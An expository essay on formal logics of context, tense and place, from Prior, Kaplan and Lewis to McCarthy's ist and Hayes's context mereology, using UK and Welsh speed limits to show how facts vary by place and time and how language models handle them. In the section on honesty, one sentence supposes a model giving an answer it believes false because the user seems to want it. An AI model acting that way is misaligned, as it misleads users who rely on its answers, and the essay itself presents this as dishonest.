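# Facts that hold only in some places or at some times: logics of context and exception, and honesty in language models

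## What it means for a fact to hold only somewhere or sometime

Many ordinary statements of fact are true in one place or period and false in another. Examples include statements about speed limits, emergency numbers, tax deadlines and voting ages, most of which are also rules with local exceptions. Logicians have built several formal systems for reasoning about such statements. More recently, researchers have begun to test how language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, handle them. A model answers people in many countries, often without information about where they are, so the same answer can be correct for one reader and wrong for another. This makes it harder to test whether a model is accurate, and even harder to judge whether it is honest.

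The sentence "The default speed limit on a street with street lights is 30 mph" is true in England. It was true in Wales until September 2023, when the default fell to 20 mph. Councils in both countries can set a different limit on a particular road, so someone who knows the default may still be wrong about the limit on that road.

### The law behind the example

The British government's page *Speed limits* gives the default for roads with street lights as 30 mph in England, Scotland and Northern Ireland and 20 mph in Wales, "unless there are signs showing otherwise". In England and Wales, the default applies to "restricted roads" under the *Road Traffic Regulation Act 1984*. The basic test in section 82 is whether the road has street lamps no more than 200 yards apart. Section 81 makes it unlawful to drive on a restricted road at more than 30 mph, but lets national authorities change that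 figure by order. Welsh ministers lowered it to 20 mph through *The Restricted Roads (20 mph Speed Limit) (Wales) Order 2022*, which took effect on 17 September 2023.

The Order leaves the printed words of the Act unchanged but requires readers to take "30 miles per hour" as meaning "20 miles per hour" for Wales. In April 2024, the official text of section 81 still had the old number, under a notice that there were no known outstanding changes. Someone who read only the statute could have got the wrong limit for Cardiff.

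Browning (2026) reports in *Welsh road casualties fall 35% on 20mph and 30mph roads* that the length of Welsh road with a 20 mph limit rose from about 870 km to 13,000 km, while the length with a 30 mph limit fell from around 13,100 km to 980 km.

The Welsh default of 20 mph still stands in December 2026. The Senedd, the Welsh parliament, voted by 51 to 37 against a Reform UK motion that called on ministers to scrap it, as Bro Radio reported in *Senedd Members reject Reform bid to scrap 20mph speed limits* on 2 October. On 4 December ministers were still drafting exceptions. Wallace (2026) describes one in *Plans to keep Llanidloes bypass at 60mph despite 20mph rules*, for 358 metres of trunk road outside a small town in mid-Wales. The stretch has street lamps, which makes it a restricted road, but the limit there is 60 mph, not 30 mph or the Welsh default of 20 mph. Ministers propose a new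 order to keep the 60 mph limit, and the public has until Christmas Day to object.

A traffic authority (the council, for most roads) can make an exception in two main ways. It can direct that a lit road is not a restricted road. Or it can make a speed limit order for the road, which is then not restricted while the order is in force, as the Welsh Government explains in its guidance to authorities on 30 mph limits. In both cases the default stays the same but no longer applies to that road. The Welsh guidance accepts 30 mph on main roads away from town centres and advises against it within 100 metres' walk of a school. Authorities may depart from the guidance if they give reasons.

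English councils mostly make exceptions in the other direction. The Department for Transport's *Setting local speed limits* (2024), which applies only to England, gives 30 mph as the national limit on lit roads, but authorities can set another where local conditions call for it. The department wants 20 mph limits only in selected places, but its guidance does not bind councils. Greenwich, in London, is going ahead with a borough-wide 20 mph limit in March or April 2027. Chamberlain (2026), in *Twenty's finally plenty*, reports that the traffic order will cover every council-run road except one dual carriageway, which is an exception to the exception. Roads controlled by Transport for London also fall outside the order, and some of them already have 20 mph limits.

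### Index, missing index, default and dispute

A sentence's *index* is the place and time relative to which it is true or false. "The default on a lit street in Wales on 1 March 2024 is 20 mph" includes its index, so a reader can check it without asking for more information. A rule's *validity period* is the dates between which it holds, and a *jurisdiction* is the territory over which one body of law applies. The boundaries of a jurisdiction do not always match the area where a fact holds. England and Wales share the Act and the 200-yard test but have different default speed limits. Place and time are also not always enough to determine whether a sentence is true. On a single carriageway outside a built-up area, a goods vehicle of more than 7.5 tonnes may travel at 50 mph in England and Wales and 40 mph in Scotland, while a car may travel at 60 mph in all three, so the index must also include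 the kind of vehicle.

The original sentence about the 30 mph default has a *missing index*: it names no country or date, so it can't be checked until someone supplies them. In conversation people rarely notice the omission, because the speaker's own situation supplies both. A driving instructor in Bristol who says "the default is 30" doesn't disagree with one in Cardiff who says "the default is 20", because the first means in England now and the second means in Wales now. A language model's own situation supplies neither the country nor the date.

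A *default* is a rule that holds unless something more specific displaces it. Even people who know the law well confuse defaults with universal rules. *Senedd Members rebuked for calling 20mph limit a ‘blanket’ restriction* (Price, 2026) reports that the Senedd's presiding officer reprimanded four members from four different parties for calling the limit "blanket". One lit road with a 60 mph limit would refute the claim that every lit road in Wales has a 20 mph limit, but not the claim that 20 mph is the default for lit roads.

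A default can also differ from what is most common. In Wales the two agree. The default is 20 mph, and the lengths that Browning gives imply that about 93 per cent of the road at either 20 or 30 mph is at 20. In Greenwich they differ. Chamberlain puts the share of the borough's streets that already have a 20 mph limit at 69 per cent, and 19 London boroughs have reached at least 90 per cent. "The default in England is 30 mph" is true in Greenwich, but a person who relied on it to guess the limit there would be wrong about most streets.

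A *disputed* claim is different again. During the Senedd debate, the Reform member Jason O'Connell cited 91 deaths on Welsh roads in 2025 as evidence against the policy. Vikki Howells of Labour replied that deaths on roads of every speed limit are a misleading measure of a rule for built-up streets. The transport minister, Mark Hooper, counted 19 deaths on 20 mph roads in that year, and a 23 per cent fall in casualties on 20 and 30 mph roads together since the change. The Welsh Government's *Road collisions and casualties continue to fall*, a press release of 29 October 2026, reports that casualties on those roads fell by 35 per cent between the second quarter of 2023 and the same quarter of 2026. It is harder to say how much of that fall is due to the limit. The same release reports that collisions on all Welsh roads fell by 19 per cent between 2025 and 2026, when the limit had been in force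 for well over a year, so other causes probably contributed too.

A rough way to tell whether a fact varies by place or time, or is actually in dispute, is to add the place and dates to the claim and see whether the disagreement ends. Adding them resolves the disagreement between the two driving instructors. The claim "the 20 mph default has made Welsh roads safer since 2023" already includes the place and period, but people still disagree about it because they differ over the evidence.

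Some claims are harder to classify. *Relativism and Disagreement* (MacFarlane, 2006) discusses claims about what is funny, delicious or likely. Philosophers have often proposed that the truth of such claims depends on a subject whom the sentence does not mention, which looks like a missing index. If one person calls a dish "delicious to me" and another calls it "not delicious to me", their disagreement disappears, as the instructors' does. But when they say only "it is delicious" and "it is not delicious", they commonly feel that they disagree, even though each knows that the other is going by their own taste. The instructors feel no such disagreement over their bare sentences once each knows where the other works. Speed limits are easier because a public record settles the answer once the index is supplied.

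### Three places and three dates

Philosophers of language distinguish the circumstances in which someone speaks from those the sentence is about. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Indexicals* covers words such as "here" and "today", which refer to different things depending on who says them and when. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Meaning and Context-Sensitivity* describes the standard two-step treatment, in which the speaker, time and place of an utterance first fix what the words refer to, and one then asks whether the result is true at a given world and time.

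Questions to a chatbot need something similar, with one addition. Suppose a woman in Cardiff asks about the default speed limit on lit streets in Bristol, where she is driving tomorrow. The question is about Bristol, so her being in Cardiff has no bearing on the answer. A system that read her location from her phone and answered "20 mph" would be wrong, even though its information was correct. If she asks about "my street", the place the question is about and the place where she is are the same. If she asks only "what is the default limit on a street with lights?", her location is decent evidence of what she means, though not proof, since she may be planning a trip. If a model answers this last question with only a number, the place where that number applies is the *assumed place*, which may be neither where she is nor where she is going.

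The date a question is about can likewise differ from the date it is asked. An insurer who asks in December 2026 about a collision in Cardiff in June 2023 needs the speed limit that applied at the time of the collision, 30 mph, so the date of asking is irrelevant. That date matters a great deal for a question about the current limit, but a model may not have it. The model's training text ends at some date, usually months or more before anyone asks it a question.

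A model can sometimes work out what is true after that end date. Welsh ministers made their Order fourteen months before it took effect, so training text ending in January 2023 could include both the Welsh default of 30 mph and its planned change to 20 mph in September. A model trained on that text has the information to answer correctly if it is given today's date, but without the date it would naturally give the old limit. However, a model whose training text ends in August 2026 cannot rule out that ministers have since abolished the default, unless someone supplies newer information.

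### Language models, honesty and accuracy

A language model is a very large mathematical function that takes in text and computes how likely each possible word, or piece of a word, is to come next. A program picks one, adds it to the text and repeats the process until there is an answer. In *pretraining*, developers adjust the function's billions of internal numbers so that it gets better at predicting an enormous collection of web pages, books and other writing. In *instruction tuning*, they train it further on examples of requests with good responses, and often on ratings of its own responses, so that it answers a question when it might otherwise have added more questions.

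Pretraining text rarely labels each fact with the place and period in which it holds. Decades of writing about British roads, along with the wording of the Act, give 30 mph as the limit on lit streets in Wales, while writing since 2023 gives 20 mph. Experiments are needed to find out how well a model keeps the two limits apart.

Many chatbots use *retrieval*, in which software searches for documents relevant to a question and gives the model passages from them along with the question. Retrieval can make up for an old training date. It helps less when the question doesn't say which place it is about, because the search lacks that information too. It can also return an official page that is misleading, as section 81 is for Wales. *Supplied text* is any text that a model receives with a question, whether from a search or from the user.

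A statement is honest if the speaker believes it and accurate if it is true. A model that learned only the old Welsh rule and answers "30 mph" for Cardiff is inaccurate but not dishonest. A model that learned the new rule and answers "30 mph" because the user seems to want that answer is dishonest, even if the street happens to be a 30 mph exception. Philosophers disagree about whether models have beliefs. In practice, researchers often define lying relative to something weaker than belief, such as the answer a model gives consistently when asked neutrally several times. Even this definition is hard to apply when the place or time is unstated. If a model has learned both the English and Welsh limits and answers "30 mph" to someone in Swansea who named no place, the answer matches what it learned for England and contradicts what it learned for Wales. Whether the answer is honest then depends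 on which country we take it to be about.

### What the different kinds of evidence can show

Given a set of rules with their places, dates and exceptions, a logic determines which conclusions follow, and so what a correct answer would be. It does not show how any actual language model behaves.

To test whether a model's answers depend on place or time, researchers change one thing in a question, such as replacing "England" with "Wales" or 2024 with 2022, and compare the answers. Because the rest of the question stays fixed, they can attribute any difference to that change. The test questions tend to be tidier than the ones people type, and a result for one model may not hold for its successor. Audits use ordinary questions that name no place and count which country's facts the model gives. An audit can show that a model leans towards one country, but it cannot by itself show why, or whether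 the model would have given the Welsh figure if asked for it by name.

Experiments on a model's internal workings give more direct evidence of what it has stored. Researchers record the numbers a model computes as it reads a sentence, then train a simple classifier to use them to predict a date, a location, or whether the sentence is true. If the classifier succeeds, the numbers contain that information, but the model may not use it. To find out whether it does, researchers have to alter the numbers and see whether the model's answer changes.

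AI companies also publish rules for how their models should behave, which are good evidence of what a company wants but only weak evidence of how its models behave. Proposed designs for honesty tests are even weaker evidence about models, since some have never been run. Still, a careful reader can often find the flaw in a design before anyone spends money running it.

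## Logical theory: truth relative to times and places

Logicians can treat a sentence that doesn't name its time or place, such as "the default speed limit on a lit street is 20 mph", in two ways. They can let the sentence be true at some times and places and false at others, and study phrases such as "it was the case that" and "somewhere else", which change the time or place at which a sentence is evaluated. Or they can name each time or place and state that the sentence is true *at* it. Simons describes both options for places in *The logic of location*, and logicians had already tried both for times. Call the sentence about 20 mph *q*. It has been true in Wales since 17 September 2023, and it is false in England.

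### Operators for time

Arthur Prior, a logician from New Zealand, introduced tense logic in the 1950s. It adds four *operators* to ordinary logic. An operator is an expression that makes a new sentence out of an old one, as "not" does.

- P*q*: it was at some time the case that *q*
- F*q*: it will at some time be the case that *q*
- H*q*: it has always been the case that *q*
- G*q*: it is always going to be the case that *q*

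The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Temporal Logic* (1999) gives the truth conditions in terms of a set of instants, ordered from earlier to later, and a list of the instants at which *q* is true. P*q* is true at an instant *t* if *q* is true at some instant before *t*, and H*q* is true at *t* if *q* is true at every instant before *t*. F and G work the same way for later instants.

In Wales, *q* was false on 1 June 2023, but F*q* was true. On 1 March 2024, *q* was true, and so was P(not *q*), "it was once the case that the default was not 20 mph". Whether G*q* was true that day depends on what future governments do.

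None of these operators gives a date, but an insurer needs one to find the default on the day of a collision. Prior also used versions that count units of time, as in "it was the case nine months ago that". In 1947, the Polish logician Jerzy Łoś had already introduced an operator that states the time explicitly, U(*t*, *p*), which means "*p* occurs at time *t*". For Wales, U(1 June 2023, *q*) is false and U(1 March 2024, *q*) is true. Łoś suggested adding three spatial coordinates to the date so that the operator could also specify a place. *A History of Positional Logic* (Parol, 2025) credits him with the first temporal logic.

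### Operators for place

Prior experimented with place operators such as "it is the case *n* miles to the left that". Rescher and Garson (1969), in *Topological Logic*, went further and left open what a position is, so it can be a date, a spot on a map, a possible world or a seat in a lecture hall. In the notation that later became standard, R(α, *p*) means "it is true at position α that *p*". Today R(Wales, *q*) is true and R(England, *q*) is false.

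One of Rescher and Garson's axioms reduces R(β, R(α, *p*)) to R(α, *p*). For example, "It is true in England that the default in Wales is 20 mph" means the same as "the default in Wales is 20 mph", because the outer place makes no difference. The axiom works for named positions but not for distances, since ten miles north of a spot ten miles north of Cardiff is twenty miles north of Cardiff. Rescher and Garson therefore gave a second system that adds the positions together.

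Another axiom makes R(α, not *p*) equivalent to not R(α, *p*). This works for *q*, because a country's default is a fact about the country as a whole. It fails for "the limit on the street is 20 mph" in Greenwich if "true in Greenwich" means true throughout the borough. Some streets there have that limit and others don't, so neither the sentence nor its negation is true throughout. To keep the axiom, one has to choose positions as small as single streets. Parol recounts a different problem that Prior found with the axiom when it is applied to dates. It was not the case in 1850 that there were facts about Prior, but Prior denied that it was therefore the case in 1850 that there were no facts about him, because there was no such person then for the negative statement to be about. Similarly, "the default in Wales was not 20 mph in 1800" is a misleading way to say that there was no default at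 all.

Georg Henrik von Wright's "A Modal Logic of Place" (1979) uses an operator for "somewhere else" instead of names for places. E*p* is true at a place if *p* is true at some other place, so E*q* is true in England because *q* is true in Wales. "Somewhere, *p*" can be defined as "*p* or E*p*", but E can't be defined using "somewhere". Fernández-Duque (2021), in *Taming the 'elsewhere'*, cites it as well known that "elsewhere" is the more expressive of the two. The speed limits show why. If the places are the four nations of the United Kingdom, "*q* and not E*q*" is true in Wales, since no other nation has a 20 mph default. If a fifth nation exactly like Wales joined, that formula would become false in Wales, but every formula that uses only "somewhere" would keep its truth value.

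Von Wright's logic treats every other place as one step away. In *Some Logics Related to von Wright's Logic of Place*, Jansana (1994) extended it to maps where reaching another place can take up to *n* steps. Jansana also proved that the resulting logics are decidable, meaning that a mechanical procedure can determine whether any given formula is a theorem.

### Hybrid logic

Hybrid logic, which also goes back to Prior, combines the two options. It keeps the operators and adds *nominals*, sentences that are true at exactly one point. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Hybrid Logic* gives the example "It is five o'clock 15 November 2021", which is true at only one moment and so can name that moment. Braüner (2023) notes in *An Axiom System for Basic Hybrid Logic with Propositional Quantification* that a nominal can also name a person or a location.

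The formula @ᵢ*p* means "at *i*, *p*", and it is true if *p* is true at the point that *i* names. For speed limits, each point can be a pair of a place and a date. If *i* names Wales on 1 March 2024 and *j* names Wales on 1 June 2023, then @ᵢ*q* is true and @ⱼ*q* is false. These formulas have the same truth value wherever and whenever they are evaluated, because @ moves the evaluation to the named point. An English answer can achieve this with a *scope statement*, which is wording that specifies the place and time for which the answer holds. For example, "In Wales, since September 2023, the default is 20 mph" is true whether the reader is in Bristol or Cardiff.

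Hybrid logic with quantifiers over points can express exactly what first-order logic with identity can. In the first-order version, a time or place is one more argument of a predicate, as in *q*(Wales, 1 March 2024). Because each version can be translated into the other, the choice of notation doesn't settle whether the place and date are part of what a speaker says.

### Why one index is not enough

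Kaplan (1978) describes an index with many coordinates, among them a world, a time, a position and a speaker. A single index can't explain why "I am here now" is true whenever anyone says it but not necessarily true, since the speaker could have been elsewhere. Allowing every combination of coordinates makes the sentence false at indices where the speaker is not at the position, but allowing only combinations in which the speaker is there makes "necessarily, I am here now" true.

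Krister Segerberg's *Two-Dimensional Modal Logic* illustrates the same need with the difference between "tomorrow" and "on the following day". Suppose that on 16 September 2023 someone in Cardiff said, "Every day until now, it has been true that the limit changes tomorrow." That was true, because "tomorrow" meant 17 September whichever past day one considers. If the speaker had said "on the following day" instead, the sentence would have meant that the limit had been changing daily. Evaluating the original sentence requires one date that varies over the past days and another that stays fixed at the day of speaking.

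Kaplan's "Demonstratives", which circulated in 1977 and was published in 1989, turns this into a general theory, the two-step treatment described earlier. The situation of speech determines the *content*, which is what the speaker has said. A circumstance, meaning a possible world and usually a time, then determines whether that content is true. "The default here is 20 mph" has different contents in Cardiff and Bristol but the same *character*, Kaplan's term for the rule that leads from situation to content. If someone in Cardiff asks, "What would the limit here be if ministers had scrapped the policy?", "here" still means Wales and only the circumstance changes.

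Kaplan denied that English has any operator that shifts the situation of speech, but Gaifman (2008), in *Contextual logic with modalities for time and space*, adds operators to first-order logic that stand for contexts. Applying one of these operators to a sentence has the same effect as placing the sentence in that context. Kaplan uses "context" to mean the situation of speech, while in the formula ist(*c*, *p*), "*p* is true in context *c*", a context can also be a country, a period or a document.

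David Lewis's "Index, Context, and Content" (1980) explains why neither the situation of speech nor the index can replace the other. A situation of speech has too many features to list. An index is a short list of the features that phrases in the language can shift one at a time, such as the place in "somewhere the sun is shining". Shifting one feature alone often produces a combination in which nobody could be speaking. For example, if we move only the date of a present-day conversation back to 1850, the speakers do not yet exist. Lewis therefore evaluates a sentence at both a situation and an index. The index starts out matching the situation, and operators such as "somewhere" then alter it. He thinks it matters little whether a theory evaluates a sentence in Kaplan's two steps or in one, since either account can be converted into the other. He warns against assuming that what a sentence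 contributes to longer sentences is also what people believe when they accept it.

### The unspoken place

The sentence "It is raining" contains no word for a place, but rain always falls somewhere. John Perry discusses the sentence in *Computing Natural Language* (edited by Aliseda, van Glabbeek and Westerstahl, 1998). In his example, a woman on the phone to a relative some miles away tells the family around her, "It is raining," meaning that it is raining where the relative is. Perry calls the place an *unarticulated constituent* because it is part of what she said but no part of her sentence stands for it.

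If she had said "It is raining here", a listener would have needed only to find out where she was. The meanings of the words in "It is raining" don't specify which fact to look for, so he has to work out what she was talking about from what he knows of the conversation. Someone who reads "the default is 30" on an undated web page has the same problem.

Perry also asks when people can leave the place out. The inhabitants of his imaginary Z-land never hear about the weather anywhere else, so for them "it is raining" can only mean that it is raining in Z-land. Once they become nomads, each remark still works when they make it, because it concerns wherever they are. But they would be wrong to pool their remarks and conclude from several dry days in different places that tomorrow will be dry too. Similarly, if a lorry driver noted "30 on Monday, 20 on Tuesday, 30 on Wednesday" without the countries,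 the record would look like a single law changing daily.

### Does a belief include its time and place?

Philosophers call what a person believes or asserts a *proposition*. *Eternalists* hold that a complete proposition includes its time, so its truth value never changes. Suppose one person in Cardiff said "the default is 30" in 2022 and another says it there today. Eternalists hold that they express two propositions, the first true and the second false. *Temporalists* hold that they express a single proposition, which was true and has become false. Prior was a temporalist. The philosophers W. V. Quine and J. J. C. Smart disagreed and, as Parol reports, regarded a statement whose truth varies as incomplete.

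Ordinary talk favours the temporalists, since people say "that used to be true". Kaplan added a grammatical argument that "it was the case that" must apply to something whose truth value can change. If "the default is 20 mph" already expressed a proposition about one particular day, that proposition would be true at every time or at none, and adding "it was the case that" would have no effect. Jeffrey King replied in "Tense, Modality, and Semantic Values" (2003) that tenses quantify over times directly, as in "there is an earlier time at which the default is 20 mph", and so are not operators. I think Lewis's warning supplies a better reply because it leaves tense logic intact: the things operators work on may change truth value over time even if the things people believe do not.

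Mark Richard's "Temporalism and Eternalism" (1981) gives the best-known argument for eternalism. In a version adapted to speed limits, Mary believed in 2022 that the default in Cardiff is 30 mph, and she still believes everything she believed then. If temporalism is right, she must now believe that the default in Cardiff is 30 mph. But she has read about the change and doesn't believe this. She has kept the belief that the default was 30 mph *in 2022*, which looks like an eternalist proposition.

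A temporalist can reply that Mary has not kept everything. She gave up the belief that the default is 30 and took on the belief that it was 30. A subtler reply can draw on François Recanati's *Perspectival Thought* (2007), which separates the content of a thought, which can be neutral about time, from the situation the thought concerns. Mary's belief of 2022 was about the situation in 2022, and to keep it she must go on applying the same content to that situation, whatever she thinks about the present one. This reply succeeds, but it again requires a person to keep track of the date. Eternalism gives the simpler account of memory. Temporalism better explains why Mary in 2022 and a driver who still thinks today that the default is 30 both drive at 30.

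Philosophers have a parallel dispute about place. Jason Stanley's "Context and Logical Form" (2000) argues that "it is raining" contains a hidden variable for a place, like the *x* in an algebraic formula. Stanley's evidence is sentences such as "every time John lights a cigarette, it rains", which can mean that it rains wherever John is at the time. According to Stanley, the place can vary with the occasion only if the sentence has a variable for "every time" to control. "Wherever she drives, the default is 30" seems to work similarly.

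Recanati answers that a phrase such as "wherever she drives" adds its own slot for a place, so the longer sentence doesn't show that the shorter one has a slot. He also describes a territory full of rain detectors, each of which sets off a bell in a monitoring room. A weatherman next door hears the bell and shouts "It's raining!" without any particular place in mind. Stanley's side can say that the place is then the whole territory, which makes the example less decisive. Legal defaults favour Stanley's side more than rain does, because it is hard to imagine someone asserting that the default is 30 with no jurisdiction in mind, however vaguely.

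### Truth that depends on who is judging

Temporalists and eternalists agree that once someone has spoken, the time that matters is settled, and everyone who assesses the remark should reach the same verdict. John MacFarlane rejects this for some claims. In *Assessment Sensitivity* (2014), he proposes that their truth can depend on the situation of the person assessing them as well as that of the person who made them.

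Speed limits do not need this treatment. The driving instructors in Bristol and Cardiff were each talking about one country, and whether each was right depends on that country's law, regardless of who is judging.

A better case is a driver who has seen no signs and sincerely says "the limit on this road might be 30", when the passenger has just seen a 20 mph sign. If the truth of "might" depends on what the *speaker* knows, the remark is true, and the passenger should agree that it is. But many people feel that the passenger can contradict the driver by saying "No, it can't be, it's 20". On MacFarlane's view, the truth of the remark depends on what the person assessing it knows. It is then true as assessed by the driver and false as assessed by the passenger, and neither is mistaken about the words or about what they know.

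MacFarlane does not think this makes every claim equally good. For him, the practical difference is when a speaker must take a claim back. Once the driver sees the sign, he must withdraw his remark, even though he was entitled to make it. If its truth depended only on what he knew when he spoke, he could insist he had been right. MacFarlane treats some claims about the future similarly. If it was genuinely open in 2021 whether Wales would lower its default speed limit, then "the default in Wales will be 20 mph on 1 March 2024" was neither true nor false as assessed in 2021, but someone looking back today should call it true.

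The evidence on how people judge such remarks is mixed. Joshua Knobe and Seth Yalcin reported experiments in 2014 in which participants tended not to call a "might" claim false because of what someone learned later, but thought it appropriate for the speaker to take it back. These results fit MacFarlane's account of retraction better than his account of truth.

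## Logical theory: contexts as objects that can be reasoned about

Operators for time and place are useful once someone has noticed that time and place matter. In 2022, a person compiling a database of British road law could have entered "the default on a lit street is 30 mph" without naming a country, because all four nations had the same default. When Wales changed its default in 2023, that entry became wrong there. Adding a country to every entry would fix the problem but require rewriting the database and every program that reads it.

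John McCarthy, the computer scientist who coined the term "artificial intelligence" in 1955, thought any axiom could fail in a wider context. In *Generality in Artificial Intelligence* (1986), he imagines a critic who answers each axiom by describing such a context. For example, a definition of "on" that lets a program draw conclusions from "the book is on the table" has to cover what may lie between the book and the table, and how much gravity a spacecraft needs for the word to apply inside it. Aiming for the widest context doesn't help, because "There simply isn't a most general context." Very general axioms are also longer than people need for everyday purposes.

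McCarthy proposed keeping the short axiom, attaching it to a named context, and writing further axioms about how contexts relate. The owner of the 2022 database could then leave its entries unchanged, name the collection "UK road law before 17 September 2023", and state separately what had changed.

### Truth in a context

The basic formula is ist(*c*, *p*), which means "*p* is true in context *c*". McCarthy's *Notes on Formalizing Context* (1993) illustrates it with the name Holmes. "Holmes is a detective" is true in the context of the Sherlock Holmes stories, and "Holmes is a Supreme Court Justice" is true in the context of US legal history. A second expression, value(*c*, *e*), stands for what the term *e* refers to in *c*. The number of Holmes's wives is 0 in the stories and 1 in legal history. Some terms have no value in some contexts. For example, the maiden name of Holmes's mother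 is Jackson in legal history but has no value in the stories.

For speed limits, take three contexts, all dated December 2026:

- value(England, default) = 30 mph
- value(Wales, default) = 20 mph
- ist(UK, *m*), where *m* is "speed limits are in miles per hour"

In the UK context "default" has no single value.

*Entering* a context means dropping the label and reasoning with the bare statements. *Leaving* it means putting the label back on the conclusion. Suppose that in the Wales context High Street is a restricted road, and restricted roads have a limit of 20 mph. Someone who enters the context can conclude by ordinary logic that the limit on High Street is 20 mph. When they leave, the conclusion becomes ist(Wales, "the limit on High Street is 20 mph"). This remains correct in a conversation about Bristol, where the bare conclusion might be wrong because Bristol could have a High Street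 too.

### Lifting rules

A *lifting rule* specifies when a statement that is true in one context may be carried into another. McCarthy and Saša Buvač give several in their chapter of the collection edited by Aliseda and colleagues. One of them carries statements down from a general context *c*₂ to a more specialised context *c*₁:

specializes(*c*₁, *c*₂) and ist(*c*₂, *p*) and not ab(*p*, *c*₁, *c*₂) → ist(*c*₁, *p*)

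Here "ab" stands for "abnormal" and marks the exceptions. Wales specialises the UK, *m* is true in the UK, and nobody has marked *m* as abnormal for Wales, so speed limits in Wales are in miles per hour. Suppose the UK context also contains *r*, "the default is 30 mph", left over from 2022. The rule correctly applies *r* to England but wrongly applies it to Wales. Adding ab(*r*, Wales, UK) blocks the inference for Wales. The rule is *defeasible*, meaning it normally holds but gives way to exceptions. Using it requires a logic that treats a statement as normal until there is reason not to.

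McCarthy and Buvač also give an upward version of the rule, which carries statements from a narrower context to a broader one. This version is riskier for speed limits because it makes the Welsh default of 20 mph the default for the whole UK unless someone marks the Welsh statement as abnormal. In 1986 McCarthy had left open how upward inheritance should differ from downward.

It is safer to change a statement when moving it to a broader context. "The default is 20 mph" in the Wales context can become "in Wales, the default is 20 mph" in the UK context. McCarthy and Buvač give an exact counterpart for time, in which *p* is true in a context specialised to time *t* if and only if "at *t*, *p*" is true in the original context. The added phrase limits where or when the statement applies, as a scope statement does in an English answer.

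Numbers may need changing too. In another of their examples, General Electric's database lists a jet engine at $3,600,000 without spare parts. In the US Navy's database, the engine's "price" also includes fan blades at $5,000 and a two-year warranty at $6,000. Copying General Electric's figure into the Navy's database would give the wrong price, so a lifting rule adds the three amounts to get $3,611,000.

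### Contexts in a working system

R. V. Guha, whose 1991 Stanford thesis developed McCarthy's idea, built contexts into Cyc, a long-running project to write down common-sense knowledge in logical form. According to Lenat's *The Dimensions of Context-Space* (1998), Cyc held more than 100,000 rules by 1989, and its builders could no longer fit them all into one "flat" world. So they split the collection into hundreds of contexts, each with a set of assumptions and a set of statements that hold under them.

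When we move a statement to a context that doesn't share its assumptions, we have to add those assumptions to the statement. In Lenat's example, a context about infantry combat assumes that every person is a male soldier, and contains the rule "almost everyone over 30 has a wife". In a general context, the rule has to become "almost every male infantry soldier over 30 has a wife". Similarly, a database of Welsh road law omits "in Wales" from its statements.

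Lenat judged this first attempt inadequate. General lifting took so much computation that the builders allowed only trivial cases. Cyc could have "if P then Q" in one context and P in another, and still fail to derive Q in a third because it could not import both statements there. The builders also found it hard to decide which context a new statement belonged in, or which context a question came from.

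In *Propositional Logic of Context*, Buvač and Mason (1993) added ist to ordinary propositional logic and gave each context its own vocabulary, so a statement can be meaningful in one context and meaningless in another. For example, "This is a restricted road" has a meaning in Welsh law but none in French law. Buvač and Mason proved the system sound and complete, meaning its rules derive every formula that is true in all models and no others.

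In this system one can name a context but cannot express generalisations over contexts, such as "in every country that measures speed in kilometres per hour, *p*". Buvač's *Quantificational Logic of Context* (1996) adds quantifiers over contexts, which are also needed to state a lifting rule that covers every pair of contexts.

### Contexts with languages of their own

Fausto Giunchiglia, Luciano Serafini, Chiara Ghidini and colleagues in Italy developed a rival approach, *multi-context systems*. McCarthy states lifting rules in an outer context that can refer to all the others, whereas Giunchiglia starts from separate contexts. *The Use of Situation Theory in Context Modeling* (Akman and Surav, 1997) describes each of these contexts as consisting of a language, a set of axioms and its own inference machinery. *Bridge rules* connect the contexts. Each rule has a premise in one context and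 a conclusion in another, which can be in a different language.

For example, road signs give speed limits in kilometres per hour in the Republic of Ireland and in miles per hour in Northern Ireland. A satnav could keep a separate database for each, with a plain number for every road, and use a bridge rule to turn "limit = 50" in the first into "limit = 31" in the second, so neither database needs a term for the other's unit.

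In 2001 Ghidini and Giunchiglia gave these systems a semantics called *local models*. Their standard example is a box divided into six sectors, two deep and three wide, with two observers looking in from adjacent sides. Neither can judge depth, so one sees two positions where a ball might be and the other sees three. Each observer has a small model of what is visible from one side, and the theory contains no complete description of the box. A *compatibility relation* rules out certain pairs of models. For example, if one observer sees a ball, the other must see at least one too, though possibly in a position that the first has no word for.

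In "Comparing Formal Theories of Context in AI" (2004), Serafini and Paolo Bouquet proved that Buvač and Mason's logic can be translated into a particular class of multi-context systems. The reverse translation fails if lifting axioms are the only means of representing bridge rules. It succeeds with other kinds of axiom under some important restrictions, including that every context has the same finite language. Multi-context systems therefore have an advantage where sources use different vocabularies, as in the Irish example. The choice matters much less for English and Welsh speed limits, which share a statute and its terms.

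### Why "not true in the UK" differs from "false in the UK"

Neither approach settles what it means for a statement to be true in a region whose parts differ. The logician Patrick Hayes worked this out in *Context Mereology* (2007) by treating contexts as things with parts. He starts from the assumption, shared by most logics of context, that ist(*c*, "P and Q") holds exactly when ist(*c*, P) and ist(*c*, Q) both hold. This fits the idea that ist means true *throughout* the context.

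People often mean something weaker than ist(*c*, P), namely that P is true somewhere in the context *c*. Hayes gives the example of a traveller who was "in seven states" on 30 April. "I am in Texas" was true at some time that day, and so was "I am in Mississippi", but the traveller was never in both at once. Hayes calls this weaker relation wist, and defines wist(*c*, P) to mean that ist(*c*, not P) fails.

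Let *q* again be "the default on a lit street is 20 mph".

- ist(UK, *q*) fails, because *q* is false in England.
- ist(UK, not *q*) also fails, because *q* is true in Wales.
- wist(UK, *q*) and wist(UK, not *q*) both hold.

So *q* is not true in the UK, but it isn't false there either, if "false" means false throughout. The same gap appeared for streets in Greenwich, where it violated one of Rescher and Garson's axioms. A true-or-false question about *q* "in the UK" has no correct answer unless its author has decided which of the two relations it is about.

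Choosing smaller places closes the gap, and Hayes identified conditions under which this always works. There are six:

1. Truth throughout a context distributes over "and", as above.
2. No context makes both P and not P true throughout.
3. Parthood behaves normally. For example, a part of a part is a part.
4. Whatever is true throughout a context is true throughout each of its parts.
5. If P is true somewhere in a context, then the context has a part throughout which P is true.
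6. If one context is not part of another, some statement is true throughout the second but not throughout the first.

By the first two conditions, P and not P can't both be true throughout a context. If one of them isn't, the other is true somewhere in the context, and by the fifth condition it is true throughout some part of it. Every context therefore has a part that settles P. Within that part there is a smaller one that settles the next statement, and so on. Hayes calls a series of shrinking parts that settles every statement a *point*. At a point, a statement is false exactly when it is not true. Hayes then proves that a statement is true throughout a context exactly when it is true at every point inside it, and true somewhere in the context exactly when it is true at one or more of those points.

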